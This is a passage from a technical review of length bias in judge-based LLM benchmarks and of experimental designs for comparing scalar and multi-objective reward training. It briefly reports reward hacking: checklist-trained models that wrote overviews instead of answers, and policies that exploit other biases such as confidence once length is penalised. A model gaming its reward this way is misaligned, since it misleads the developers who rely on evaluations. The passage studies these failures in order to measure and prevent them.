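*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* shows that the LC win rate remains sensitive to length even for a model with ordinary answers. Its method, LIFT, trains models to obey word limits by adding limits to the prompts in existing preference data and relabelling the pairs. If the better answer breaks the limit, it becomes the rejected one. Changing the limit in the prompt moved the LC win rate of a LIFT-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct model from 23% to 29%.

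With no length limit in the prompt, the same model scored 26.5%, and a model trained with ordinary DPO scored 26.3%. One sentence in the prompt therefore had a much larger effect than the choice between the two training methods. Part of the 6-point range may reflect quality, since a very tight limit makes the model leave out useful content. Running all arms of a comparison under the same two or three length instructions tests whether their ranking depends on the prompt.

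The same work proposes a length-instructed win rate as an alternative. Each AlpacaEval prompt gets a word limit equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer serves as the baseline. An answer over the limit loses automatically. Otherwise the judge compares the two answers without seeing the limit. Padding no longer helps, but the score now mixes answer quality with adherence to the limit. A Llama-2-70B model trained with ordinary DPO won 4.6% of these comparisons, and one trained with LIFT won 13.6%. The DPO model exceeded the limit 65.8% of the time and the LIFT model 7.1%. Among answers within the limit, the win rates are about 13.5% and 14.6%. Those answers cover different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but most of the 9-point gap evidently came from answers that exceeded the limit.

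### Short answers that failed

The truncation test by Dubois and colleagues showed that the correction can partly make up for losses caused by cutting answers short. Something similar can happen without cheating, because a low token cap, a model that stops too early or a habit of refusing will also produce short, bad answers. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, a heavy weight on harmlessness left one reply as just "Hi there." An arm that gives such short replies to difficult instructions will lose those comparisons, and the regression may attribute some of the losses to length.

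An LC win rate well above the raw one is normal for a concise model, but it is a warning sign when the arm's lengths include a cluster of very short answers. Someone should read those answers. If they are failures, the analyst can fit the regression without them and then count each as a loss when averaging. A large drop in the score means the correction had been inflating it by offsetting those failures.

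### A different judge, baseline or set of prompts

Many papers report an "LC win rate" from a modified benchmark, often to save money, and each modification changes what the win rate means. For example, Zhao and colleagues used Llama-3-70B as the judge, and the study that introduced APO-hinge-zero used text-davinci-003 as the baseline.

Changing the judge can raise or lower scores considerably. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, had two judges grade the same answers on Arena-Hard-v2, a newer version of Arena-Hard. A model trained only for quality scored 21.0 on the hard prompts with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 14.3 with a large Qwen3.5 model. On creative writing, it scored 48.2 with GPT-4.1 and 59.9 with Qwen3.5. These scores are not length-controlled, but such shifts also affect LC win rates. A new judge also requires a new length coefficient,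 since two judges may not favour length equally.

Changing the baseline changes the target length, because "equal length" means equal to the length of the baseline's responses. It also changes the size of the win-rate gap between arms. Suppose two arms differ by 0.30 in log-odds. The gap is 7.4 points if the weaker arm beats the baseline half the time, but 3.0 points if it wins only 10% of the time. A 3-point gain in one paper can therefore be as large in log-odds as a 7-point gain in another, even if both length corrections work perfectly.

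Using a subset of the prompts changes the average too, since some instructions suit a given model better than others. It also leaves fewer verdicts for estimating each model's three coefficients.

The stored instruction difficulties describe how hard each instruction is for the GPT-4 Turbo baseline, according to the standard judge. If some prompts are dropped, the values for the rest can still be used, but if the baseline or judge changes, they are all out of date. Outdated values need not bias the result, because the regression re-estimates how much difficulty matters for each model and can give it little weight. But if an arm tends to produce longer responses on instructions where the new baseline is weak, and the old difficulties don't capture that weakness, the length coefficient will absorb some of it. The correction then removes part of an advantage that wasn't due to length.

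Re-estimating the difficulties takes verdicts on many models. With only two arms, the full regression would have 811 parameters and only 1,610 verdicts to fit them to. A more practical check is to fit each arm with and without the difficulty term and see whether the LC win rate changes. Running a public model with a known leaderboard result through the modified set-up shows how far the scale has shifted. Even then, the scores are comparable only between models that went through the same set-up.

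### When equal length is the wrong target

So far the correction has failed at its own task. Hu and colleagues dispute the task itself, because they think length matters to a judge mainly through the information that longer answers contain. They split the quality that an annotator $e$ sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

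$D$ is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency, lack of toxicity and other qualities that don't depend on length. $H$ is information mass, which is measured as conditional entropy and tends to rise with length.

To test the split, they had GPT-4 Turbo answer under different prompts and compared these answers with its normal ones. Three copies of the same answer pasted together lost to a single copy more often than not, so the judge doesn't reward length as such. Biased, illogical or toxic answers did much worse than normal ones with about the same entropy. When the prompt asked only for more or less detail, the win rate rose and fell with the entropy.

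The results support the general idea better than the formula. Hu and colleagues never measure desirability independently of the prompts that are supposed to change it. Their entropy measure also can't distinguish information the user wanted from information that merely adds variety. Entropy grows slowly with length as well. GPT-4 Turbo's 913-word answers had only about 26% more entropy on average than its 146-word answers.

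Twenty-five people who work in the technology industry also voted, with five assigned to each part of the data. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's win rates against the standard baseline under three prompts. The "quality enhancement" prompt asks for relevant, logical and richly detailed answers.

| Prompt | Human votes | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
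| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

Hu and colleagues ran the same test on Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B. Across the nine rows, the raw win rate differs from the human win rate by an average of 3.9 points, and the length-controlled win rate differs from it by 13.6. They conclude that controlling for length after the fact is unreliable.

That conclusion goes too far. The volunteers judged the answers as written, while the LC win rate estimates the result if the lengths were equal. The two should differ whenever people prefer longer answers, whatever the reason. The votes show that this preference isn't limited to language-model judges, but not whether the volunteers valued the extra content or were swayed by length itself. A correction should remove the effect only in the second case.

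The baseline's length is also an arbitrary target. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which might call for a few sentences on a phone and several pages elsewhere. The choice of target can change a ranking when length affects the judge differently in the two arms. Suppose arm A has a model term of −0.70 and a length coefficient of 0.10, and arm B has −0.80 and 0.50. At the baseline's length, A leads 33.2% to 31.0%. If both arms' responses were about half a standard deviation longer than the baseline's, B would lead 36.6% to 34.3%. An analyst can calculate these win rates from the fitted coefficients for any length that both arms produce, and a lead that holds across that range is much more reliable than a lead at one length.

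### Matching the reference to the answer

AdapAlpaca, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues propose, compares answers of similar length instead of correcting the score. It uses the five sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers from the word-range experiment as references. If the tested model writes 450 words, the judge compares its answer with the one from the 400–600 set. On these matched comparisons, the judge's win rates came within about 1 point of the human ones. The judge and the volunteers may still have disagreed on individual answers, but their overall win rates differed less once length was roughly equal.

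Hu and colleagues used the benchmark to ask how much of DPO's benefit comes from longer answers. They tested Tülu 2, a family of open chat models, before and after DPO.

| Model size | Average words, before → after | AlpacaEval, before → after | AdapAlpaca, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

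DPO helps at every model size on both benchmarks. When answers are matched for length, 68% to 84% of the gain remains, measured in percentage points. This overstates DPO's remaining gain, because scores are higher on AdapAlpaca and a point represents a smaller improvement there. In log-odds, 53% to 67% remains, so between a third and a half of the apparent gain depended on comparing answers of unequal length.

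Even this estimate depends on the length bands. GPT-4 Turbo's answers in the lowest band average 146 words and are much weaker than those in the next, which average 355. An answer that grows from 195 words to 205 is therefore compared with a much stronger reference, so the matching may overcorrect for models whose answers cross the 200-word line, as many of Tülu 2's probably did. The problem reverses at the top of the range, where the 800–1,000-word references did worse against the standard baseline than the 600–800-word ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer into a word range can also damage it. A simple question rarely needs 900 words, so beating a reference padded to that length is weak evidence of quality.

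### Choosing a second check

No alternative handles every failure, but the alternatives fail in different places.

| Check | Treatment of length | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length-balanced win rate | Averages results for longer and shorter answers | Unstable if one group is nearly empty |
| Length-normalised win rate | Divides by a function of the average length difference | Ignores variation between prompts |
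| Length-instructed win rate | Sets a limit and fails answers that exceed it | Mixes obedience with quality |
| AdapAlpaca | Uses a reference from the same word range | Wide bands and forced references |
| Arena-Hard length control | Fits one length effect alongside all the models | Assumes the effect is the same for every model |
| Instruction to the judge | Asks the judge to ignore length | Unknown effect until tested |

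The length-balanced win rate has a practical advantage, because its two group sizes show immediately whether an arm lacks short or long answers.

Telling the judge to ignore length is easy, but it can work only if the judge can follow the instruction. Repeated text is too easy a test, since GPT-4 Turbo already marked down the triple copies without the instruction. A better test is to rejudge one model's concise and detailed answers with the instruction and see whether the gap between them narrows. The test should include pairs in which the longer answer supplies a fact the user needed, because a judge that overapplies the instruction may penalise useful detail.

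Arena-Hard applies its length control after the judge has given its verdicts. It fits a Bradley-Terry model in which a verdict depends on which models wrote the answers and on the answers' relative length. A fuller version, which Liu and colleagues used to evaluate reward models, also controls for Markdown. Because all the models share one length effect, an arm whose answers are always long can still get a correction based on the others. This correction assumes that extra length affects the judge's verdicts in the same way for every model.

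Weng and colleagues applied the length correction to the small model Qwen3-4B after several kinds of reinforcement learning. One version was trained for quality alone. The others added a preference for brevity by three methods: GR³ and GRLC, which adjust the reward for length, and their own QGLAS, which gives a bonus only to shorter answers that already do well on the quality reward. The comparison doesn't test a split into attributes, but it shows how robust a ranking is.

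| Model | Hard prompts, standard | Hard prompts, length-controlled | Creative writing, standard | Creative writing, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.6 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| Quality only | 21.0 | 16.6 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| GR³ | 17.1 | 14.1 | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| GRLC | 20.1 | 16.9 | 42.5 | 41.2 |
| QGLAS | 20.4 | 17.3 | 50.5 | 48.3 |

The order of the three brevity methods holds on both sets of prompts, and no model changes rank on creative writing. On the hard prompts, however, the quality-only model drops from first place to third, and GR³ drops below the starting model. The top scores there are too close to rank with confidence, and Weng and colleagues don't treat QGLAS's small lead over quality-only training as significant.

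The two judges ranked the four trained models in the same order on both sets, although their scores differed greatly. But Weng and colleagues ran this check only on standard scores. Two judges with the same length bias would also agree, so the agreement is stronger evidence that the ranking holds across judges than that it holds after accounting for length.

Their most persuasive evidence uses no length correction. They compared QGLAS directly with the other two brevity methods, using versions that generated similar numbers of tokens. On a scale where 50 is a tie, QGLAS scored 58.7 on the hard prompts and 65.9 on creative writing against GR³, and 55.1 and 70.1 against GRLC. It won all twelve comparisons, which covered three training seeds. The direct comparison was also more sensitive, since QGLAS and GRLC were only 0.3 points apart on the hard prompts when measured against the benchmark's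 own baseline.

Weng and colleagues include the model's reasoning as well as its final answer when they count tokens. On the hard prompts, the starting model generated 6,823 tokens on average, compared with 5,379 for QGLAS, yet length control lowered its score by only 0.6 points and lowered QGLAS's by 3.1. The most likely explanation is that total tokens are a poor guide to the length of the text the judge read. For models that reason before they answer, any length match or correction should use the length of the final answer alone.

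## Building a comparison in which only the signal differs

A common comparison sets a plain scalar model against a multi-objective model whose reward also restrains length. The two models then differ in both the preference signal and the length restraint. Correcting the win rate for length afterwards can't separate the two effects, so extra training runs are needed.

### Holding the rest fixed

Both signals should come from the same prompts and answers, with the same annotators giving the overall preference and the attribute ratings, as in HelpSteer2-Preference's matched data. For DPO, both arms should also use pairs drawn from the same pool of answers. If one arm uses the best and worst of ten answers while the other has only two available, the first arm's pairs will differ more in quality, and probably in length, regardless of the signal.

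The base model, optimiser and number of training steps should match too. Equal tuning effort means trying the same number of settings in each arm and choosing among them by the same rule, on prompts excluded from the final evaluation.

A difference in reward scale between the arms can change response length. Under the penalised objective, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Suppose rewards for answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 in the scalar arm and 2 in the multi-objective arm. If $\beta$ is 0.1 in both, the multi-objective arm trains as if its $\beta$ were 0.05, and a smaller $\beta$ tends to give longer answers. Rescaling both rewards to the same within-prompt standard deviation fixes this. DPO avoids the problem because it uses only the labels, and GRPO usually standardises rewards within each group of answers.

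### The four arms

The design trains each signal with and without a length term. The LC win rates below are invented.

| | No length term | With length term | Gain from length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| Multi-objective | 31% | 35% | 4 points |
| Gain from multi-objective signal | 1 point | 1 point | |

The common comparison is between the 30% and 35% arms, which makes the multi-objective signal look responsible for all 5 points. The other two arms show that 4 of those points come from handling length and 1 from the attributes. Using a length-controlled (LC) win rate doesn't prevent this mistake, because a length term can improve the answers themselves. In the iLR-DPO experiment, for example, the length penalty raised the LC win rate by 5 points.

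The two gains need not be additive. If the last arm scored 38%, the multi-objective signal would add 1 point without a length term and 4 points with one. A paper should then report both figures, because the signal's effect depends on whether a length term is present.

In the multi-objective arm without a length term, verbosity has a weight of zero and nothing else in training refers to length. Scores on the remaining attributes may still depend on length, but that dependence is a property of the signal and belongs in the comparison. In the arms with a length term, the same coefficient can have different effects because the scalar and multi-objective rewards start with different length slopes. Each coefficient is better set separately, so that the rewards end up with the same within-prompt length slope or the trained models' answers have the same average length.

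### Sampling error on 805 prompts

If each verdict is a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ over $n$ prompts is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is 1.6 points at 30% and 1.7 points at 35%. If the two arms are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 2.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 9.6 for the 5-point gap and from −3.5 to 5.5 for the 1-point gap. AlpacaEval 2's judge returns probabilities, which makes the error of the raw win rate slightly smaller, while estimating the length coefficient adds some error to the length-controlled win rate.

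The arms answer the same prompts, however, and a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A paired analysis takes the difference between the two verdicts on each prompt and averages those differences. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the verdicts and $\rho$ is their correlation across prompts,

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho\, s_1 s_2}{n}}$$

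A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error from 2.3 points to about 1.6. The interval for the 5-point gap would then run from 1.8 to 8.2, but the interval for the 1-point gap would still run from −2.2 to 4.2. Narrowing that interval to ±1 point would take about 8,100 prompts. The four-arm design helps a little because it measures the signal's effect twice. Averaging the two estimates narrows the interval to about ±2.3 points, if all pairs of arms have the same correlation.

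For LC win rates, the simplest paired method is a bootstrap. It resamples the prompts with replacement, keeps all four arms' verdicts on each prompt together, refits the regressions and recomputes the differences. Repeating this about a thousand times gives an interval that reflects uncertainty in the length coefficients. The interval does not cover variation between training runs, so each arm also needs several random seeds.

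### Choosing the length term for the scalar arm

The simplest choice for reinforcement learning is a per-token penalty, which subtracts $\alpha$ from the reward for each token. If the reward rises by 0.3 per 100 tokens among answers to the same prompt, an $\alpha$ of 0.003 cancels the slope. The right value can drift, because the relationship between reward and length changes as the policy's answers change. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats $\alpha$ as a setting to tune. The penalty also removes only a linear relationship between reward and length.

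Length-regularised DPO (R-DPO) puts the same penalty into a loss that needs no reward model. Park and colleagues subtracted $\alpha$ per token from the reward and repeated the DPO derivation to get the loss that iLR-DPO later used. The strength of the penalty depends on $\alpha/\beta$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, ten extra tokens multiply an answer's odds at the optimum by 0.37 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but by 0.82 if $\beta$ is 0.5. An $\alpha$ tuned at one $\beta$ therefore won't suit another.

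A larger $\beta$ also shortens answers, but it limits every other change to the model too. Park and colleagues found that runs with a length penalty and a small $\beta$ produced answers as short as those from unpenalised runs with a $\beta$ of 0.5, with win rates higher by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The penalised runs had moved further from the starting model, which suggests that they had learned more than length.

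In at least one setting, summaries with a $\beta$ of 0.05, the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues call their changes in win rate statistically insignificant, but *Reward Bias Substitution* disputes this for the summaries. With 256 samples per run, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so a fall of 11 points is hard to dismiss as sampling error. The GPT-4 judge's own preference for length may explain part of the fall.

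ODIN changes the reward model instead. It adds two linear outputs, or heads, to one shared network: a quality head $r_Q$ and a length head $r_L$. Their sum has to predict the preference labels, while two further terms push the heads apart:

$$L = L_{BT}(r_Q + r_L) + \lambda_L\big(|\rho(r_Q, \text{len})| - \rho(r_L, \text{len})\big) + \lambda_O\,|W_Q W_L^{\top}|$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch, and $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the weights of the quality and length heads. The middle term raises the length head's correlation with length and pushes the quality head's towards zero. The last term makes the two heads' weights orthogonal. The developer then discards the length head and uses only the quality head for reinforcement learning. The labels are still single preferences, so a model trained this way belongs in the scalar arm.

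On a test set of human preferences, the rank correlation between the score from ODIN's quality head and length was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the quality head still favours longer answers within pairs. It ranked 82.4% of pairs correctly when annotators had chosen the longer answer and 45.4% when they had chosen the shorter one. Since annotators chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, these figures imply that the quality head preferred the longer answer in about 73%, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. ODIN's correlation is calculated across answers to different prompts, so it can reach zero even if the quality head still prefers longer answers to the same prompt.

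Post-hoc calibration has a similar weakness. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a method from Huang and colleagues (2025) that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. The method needs no retraining, but it assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. In the paper's retest, Lamparth and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and used each of five reward models to select the best one. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but that of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

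| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before | After | LC win rate against uncalibrated choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

Three models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones, probably because prompts calling for long answers also had higher average rewards, which made the pooled curve too steep. The opposite problem occurred on GSM8K, where all five models favoured longer answers within prompts after calibration, and one picked the correct answer 3.6 points less often.

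Calibration can still be useful despite these results. The effects on win rate are small, and Lamparth and colleagues used one untuned setting throughout. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, training policies with DPO on calibrated rewards raised LC win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points. But the retest is a good reason to subtract each prompt's average reward and average length before fitting the curve, so that the correction applies to the comparisons used in training.

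In a four-arm comparison, the length correction must also work in the multi-objective arm. A per-token penalty or a within-prompt calibration can be applied after any reward is computed, so either is a better default than ODIN for PPO or GRPO. For DPO, R-DPO adds the same length term to the scalar and multi-objective losses. ODIN is still worth running as an extra scalar arm, because a multi-objective method should be able to beat a strong scalar one.

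### Comparing curves instead of checkpoints

Answers grow longer during training, and at different rates in different arms, so two models saved at the same step may give answers of very different lengths. To avoid relying on one such pair, the experimenter trains each arm at several penalty strengths, saves several checkpoints from each run, and plots win rate against average response length to get a length–quality curve. If one arm has a higher win rate than the other at every length in the range they share, its advantage doesn't come from writing more.

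Chen and colleagues compared methods at similar answer lengths. They trained Vicuna-7B under many settings with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, and had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's. For each method they drew the Pareto front, which joins the runs that no other run of that method beat at the same or a shorter length. ODIN's front was higher at every length above 210 tokens, although the rival runs had a larger tuning budget and included length penalties. Eight students then compared answers from ODIN and length-penalised models matched at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens, and preferred ODIN's at all three lengths.

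Lamparth and colleagues summarise two attempts to reproduce ODIN that had less favourable results. In one, ODIN won 28% of comparisons with the unmitigated policy and lost 31%. The two policies had trained for the same number of steps, but ODIN's responses averaged 206 tokens and the unmitigated policy's averaged 261, so a judge that favours length would have put ODIN at a disadvantage. In the other, ODIN's LC win rate fell below that of its own starting model, so the training run may have failed. Neither result supports or contradicts a lead for ODIN at matched length.

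A Pareto front favours the arm with more runs because it keeps the luckiest ones. If ten runs are equally good and their measured win rates have independent errors of 1.65 points, the best will appear about 2.5 points better than it is. With three runs, the excess is about 1.4 points. The 1.1-point difference is as large as the signal's whole effect in the invented example. Each arm should therefore contribute the same number of runs, and fitting a smooth curve through all of them is safer than using the upper edge. An experimenter who does pick the best runs should compare them on a fresh set of prompts.

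Average length can also hide differences between kinds of prompt, so it helps to draw separate curves for a few of them.

### Checking what replaced length

Even a model that wins at matched length may have picked up another bias. Lamparth and colleagues call it bias substitution when suppressing one bias leads training to exploit another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each reward, with four seeds at each level.

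| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy (free-form facts) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty of 8 shortened answers and left MMLU accuracy flat, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have called it a success. But TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points, and the model became more confident in its answers even as its confidence became a poorer guide to which ones were correct. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused the harm.

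The evidence that the model exploited confidence instead of length is weaker. Reward models often score confident answers higher, and a length penalty discourages the caveats that express doubt. But Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether confidence earned more reward in these runs. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, and 15 of those came from lost accuracy. The harmful penalty also made answers much shorter than the starting model's. The penalty of 4 kept length close to the starting model's, and its effects were too small to distinguish from chance with four seeds.

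The experiment also shows why seeds matter. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. Sampling error on 1,000 questions would account for only about 3 points either side, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can rule out this kind of failure. The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the model that training starts from. The reward model, correction and test answers are the same, so every score on those answers is also the same across the four cases, even if the tester knows the answers' true quality. After training, one policy has improved cleanly, one has improved but shifted on another bias, one has swapped biases without improving, and one has got worse without swapping biases.

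A simplified version of the construction explains why. Suppose the reward gives $a$ points per standard deviation of length, and length has a correlation of $\rho$ with confidence in the starting model's answers. Rewarding length also moves confidence, because the two go together. Removing the length reward therefore changes average confidence, in standard deviations, by

$$\Delta = -\frac{\rho\, a}{\beta}$$

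If length and confidence have a correlation of $\rho = -0.4$ in the starting model's answers, and $a/\beta$ is 0.5, removing the length reward raises confidence by 0.2 standard deviations. Removing it can also lower quality if the starting model's longer answers contain more correct facts. The correlations between features in a fixed test set may differ from those in the starting model's answers.

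However, we can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true quality and every other relevant bias in the policies trained with and without the correction. In practice, we have to use a proxy for true quality, and MMLU alone would have been a bad one here. The list of biases is also never complete, so a good result means only that no bias on the list replaced length.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing reward biases and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. Five had a setting in which measured quality fell, although for two the evidence comes from the new retests. Twelve reported better policies but not the necessary changes in other biases, and thirteen didn't measure the correction's own effect on policy quality. The evidence is therefore incomplete, and most of the methods may still work as intended.

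Splitting a reward into attributes doesn't remove the need for these checks. ArmoRM's decorrelation is guaranteed only on its reference dataset, and changing one attribute's weight can also shift the other attributes. *Reward Bias Substitution* recounts an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2023) in which PPO used separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. Giving relevance more weight shortened the answers and lowered the other two rewards. This may have been an ordinary trade-off, since the experiment measured the results only with the rewards used in training.

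A multi-objective arm gives the experimenter a ready-made list of attributes to track. Scores on these attributes should come from people or from a model other than the reward model used in training, which the policy may have learned to exploit. The experimenter should also track traits that the attributes don't cover, such as sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues found that answers siding with a user whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong were about 125 characters shorter than other answers, so a length penalty could favour them. In the GRPO runs, however, the model's tendency to abandon answers under pressure did not clearly change.

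### What a paper should report

- The source of the prompts, answers and labels, and the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers in each arm.
- Results for all four arms, with the form and strength of the length term and any other step in training that depends on length.
- The number of settings and seeds tried in each arm, and the rule for choosing the reported model.
- The within-prompt standard deviation of each reward before and after the length correction, and how far each policy moved from the starting model.
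- The within-prompt reward–length correlation and slope, measured on the starting model's answers and again on the trained model's.
- Raw and LC win rates with the average length of the final answers, the judge, the baseline and the set of prompts.
- Paired confidence intervals for the differences between arms, including whether the signal's effect changes when the length term is present.
- Length–quality curves that show every run.
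- Changes in stated confidence, sycophancy, formatting and refusals relative to the arm without a length term, along with accuracy on free-form factual questions.
- A repeat of the main comparison from a second starting model, preferably from another model family.

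## Whether published multi-objective gains survive length control

Two published gains from multi-objective signals survive length control, but in both, the scalar arm used a weak source of labels. Where the scalar arm used a strong reward model, it did at least as well as the multi-objective arms, although length had exaggerated its lead. Only one comparison nearly has all four arms. In the others, it is hard to tell whether the difference came from the form of the signal, a length term or the quality of the labeller.

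### Five sources of labels for one model

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) offers the widest comparison. It starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, samples two answers per prompt from that model, and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The arms differ mainly in who or what labels the pairs:

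- Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar reward model.
- ArmoRM, the multi-objective reward model.
- Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to rate the four UltraFeedback aspects from 1 to 5. The label comes from their average.
- The same 72-billion-parameter model, prompted for one overall score out of 100 and sampled 25 times.
- Checklists. The same model writes a list of yes/no requirements for each instruction, gives each requirement a weight, and scores the answers on every requirement. Where a short program can check a requirement exactly, its result counts for half of that score. This method is called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), although it trains with DPO.

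| Labels | AlpacaEval raw | AlpacaEval LC | Arena-Hard standard | Arena-Hard style-controlled | IFEval strict | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5% | 36.2% | 51.3 | 42.8 | 72.5% | 71.4% |
| Skywork (scalar) | 44.8% | 41.5% | 55.1 | 50.3 | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| Single judge score (scalar) | 28.8% | 33.4% | 51.0 | 44.4 | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| ArmoRM | 37.6% | 38.1% | 50.8 | 46.4 | 70.2% | 70.4% |
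| Four averaged aspects | 33.7% | 38.7% | 52.8 | 47.9 | 69.1% | 72.6% |
| Checklists | 36.2% | 37.1% | 54.6 | 48.4 | 72.6% | 75.3% |

IFEval and FollowBench test whether a model follows explicit constraints in an instruction. The FollowBench figure for the four averaged aspects is doubtful because the five underlying scores average 70.1%.

Moving from the raw win rate to the LC win rate cuts Skywork's lead over the checklists from 8.6 points to 4.4, and its lead over the four averaged aspects from 11.1 to 2.8. Length therefore inflated the lead of Skywork, the scalar arm. With 805 prompts, the difference between two independent arms has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so Skywork's remaining lead over the four aspects could be noise, as could the differences among the three multi-objective arms. The checklists' LC gain of 0.9 points over the starting model is also too small to count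 as an improvement.

The paper gives no response lengths. The gap between the length-controlled (LC) and raw win rates is only a rough clue, because AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model. The starting model's LC win rate is 2.7 points above its raw one. After training on Skywork's labels, it is 3.3 points below, so those answers probably became longer. After training on the four aspects, it is 5.0 points above, which suggests shorter answers. The checklist arm's gap narrowed to 0.9 points.

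### One judge, one score or several

Three of the arms use the same 72-billion-parameter model to label the same kind of pairs, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of the signal's form. Asking for four aspects instead of one overall score raised the raw win rate by 4.9 points and the length-controlled (LC) win rate by 5.3, so the whole gain survives length control. Using checklists instead of the single score raised the raw win rate by 7.4 points and the LC win rate by 3.7, so half of that gain survives.

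But the single score was a weak baseline, since training on it left the model 2.8 LC points worse than before. One of the paper's examples suggests why. The prompt asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. One answer was correct and the other was a jumble of several languages, but the judge gave both 100. Its checklist scores for the same pair were 95.2 and 0. A score that gives full marks to an incoherent answer can't label pairs reliably, and splitting the question into parts is one way to help a prompted judge tell good answers from bad ones. A trained scalar reward model such as Skywork doesn't have this problem, and it gave the incoherent answer the lower score.

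The two prompts also differed in scale and number of samples, and the four-aspect arm had its own learning-rate schedule because that gave slightly better results.

On Arena-Hard, the correction instead increases every arm's gain, because the starting model loses 8.5 points under style control, more than any of the DPO arms. The four aspects gain 1.5 points on the standard score and 5.1 on the controlled one, and ArmoRM goes from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.6. Arena-Hard's style control covers formatting as well as length, so the starting model may have lost more points simply because it used more Markdown. Skywork ranks first on both scores.

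In a smaller experiment in the same paper, a clear difference appeared only after length control. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on checklist labels, had nearly the same raw win rate with the checking programs (11.2%) as without them (11.0%). Its length-controlled win rate was 10.5% with the programs and 13.9% without them.

### The length term inside the checklists

All the checklists share one requirement, which has the maximum weight of 100. The answer must address the request without excessive or off-topic information, in a tone that suits the context. This requirement was a response to reward hacking in early experiments, where models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

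The universal requirement's share of the total weight varies with the prompt. The translation prompt has two other requirements, each with a weight of 100, so the universal one makes up a third of the score. For a question about dyspraxia and the fire service, the model had already written requirements that the text be concise and free of irrelevant information, each with a weight of 75. Together with the universal requirement, they account for 250 of 520 points, or 48%. Another requirement on that list, that the answer cover several effects of dyspraxia, favours a longer answer.

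The instructions for scoring individual requirements also mention excessive information, so the length term is applied twice. The single-score arm used a nearly identical prompt and probably had the same instruction. Skywork's reward had no added length term. Comparing Skywork with the checklists therefore changes both the signal and the length term, which the four-arm design is meant to separate.

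The missing scalar arm needed only one more DPO run, on Skywork's labels with a length penalty in the loss. Each DPO run took only about three hours, whereas labelling the pairs with checklists took about four days on a machine with eight H100 processors. The extra run would have shown whether Skywork's lead, or its losses elsewhere, depended on verbosity. A fair checklist counterpart would drop only the words about excessive information, because removing the whole requirement could bring back the overviews.

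### Where the checklists do better

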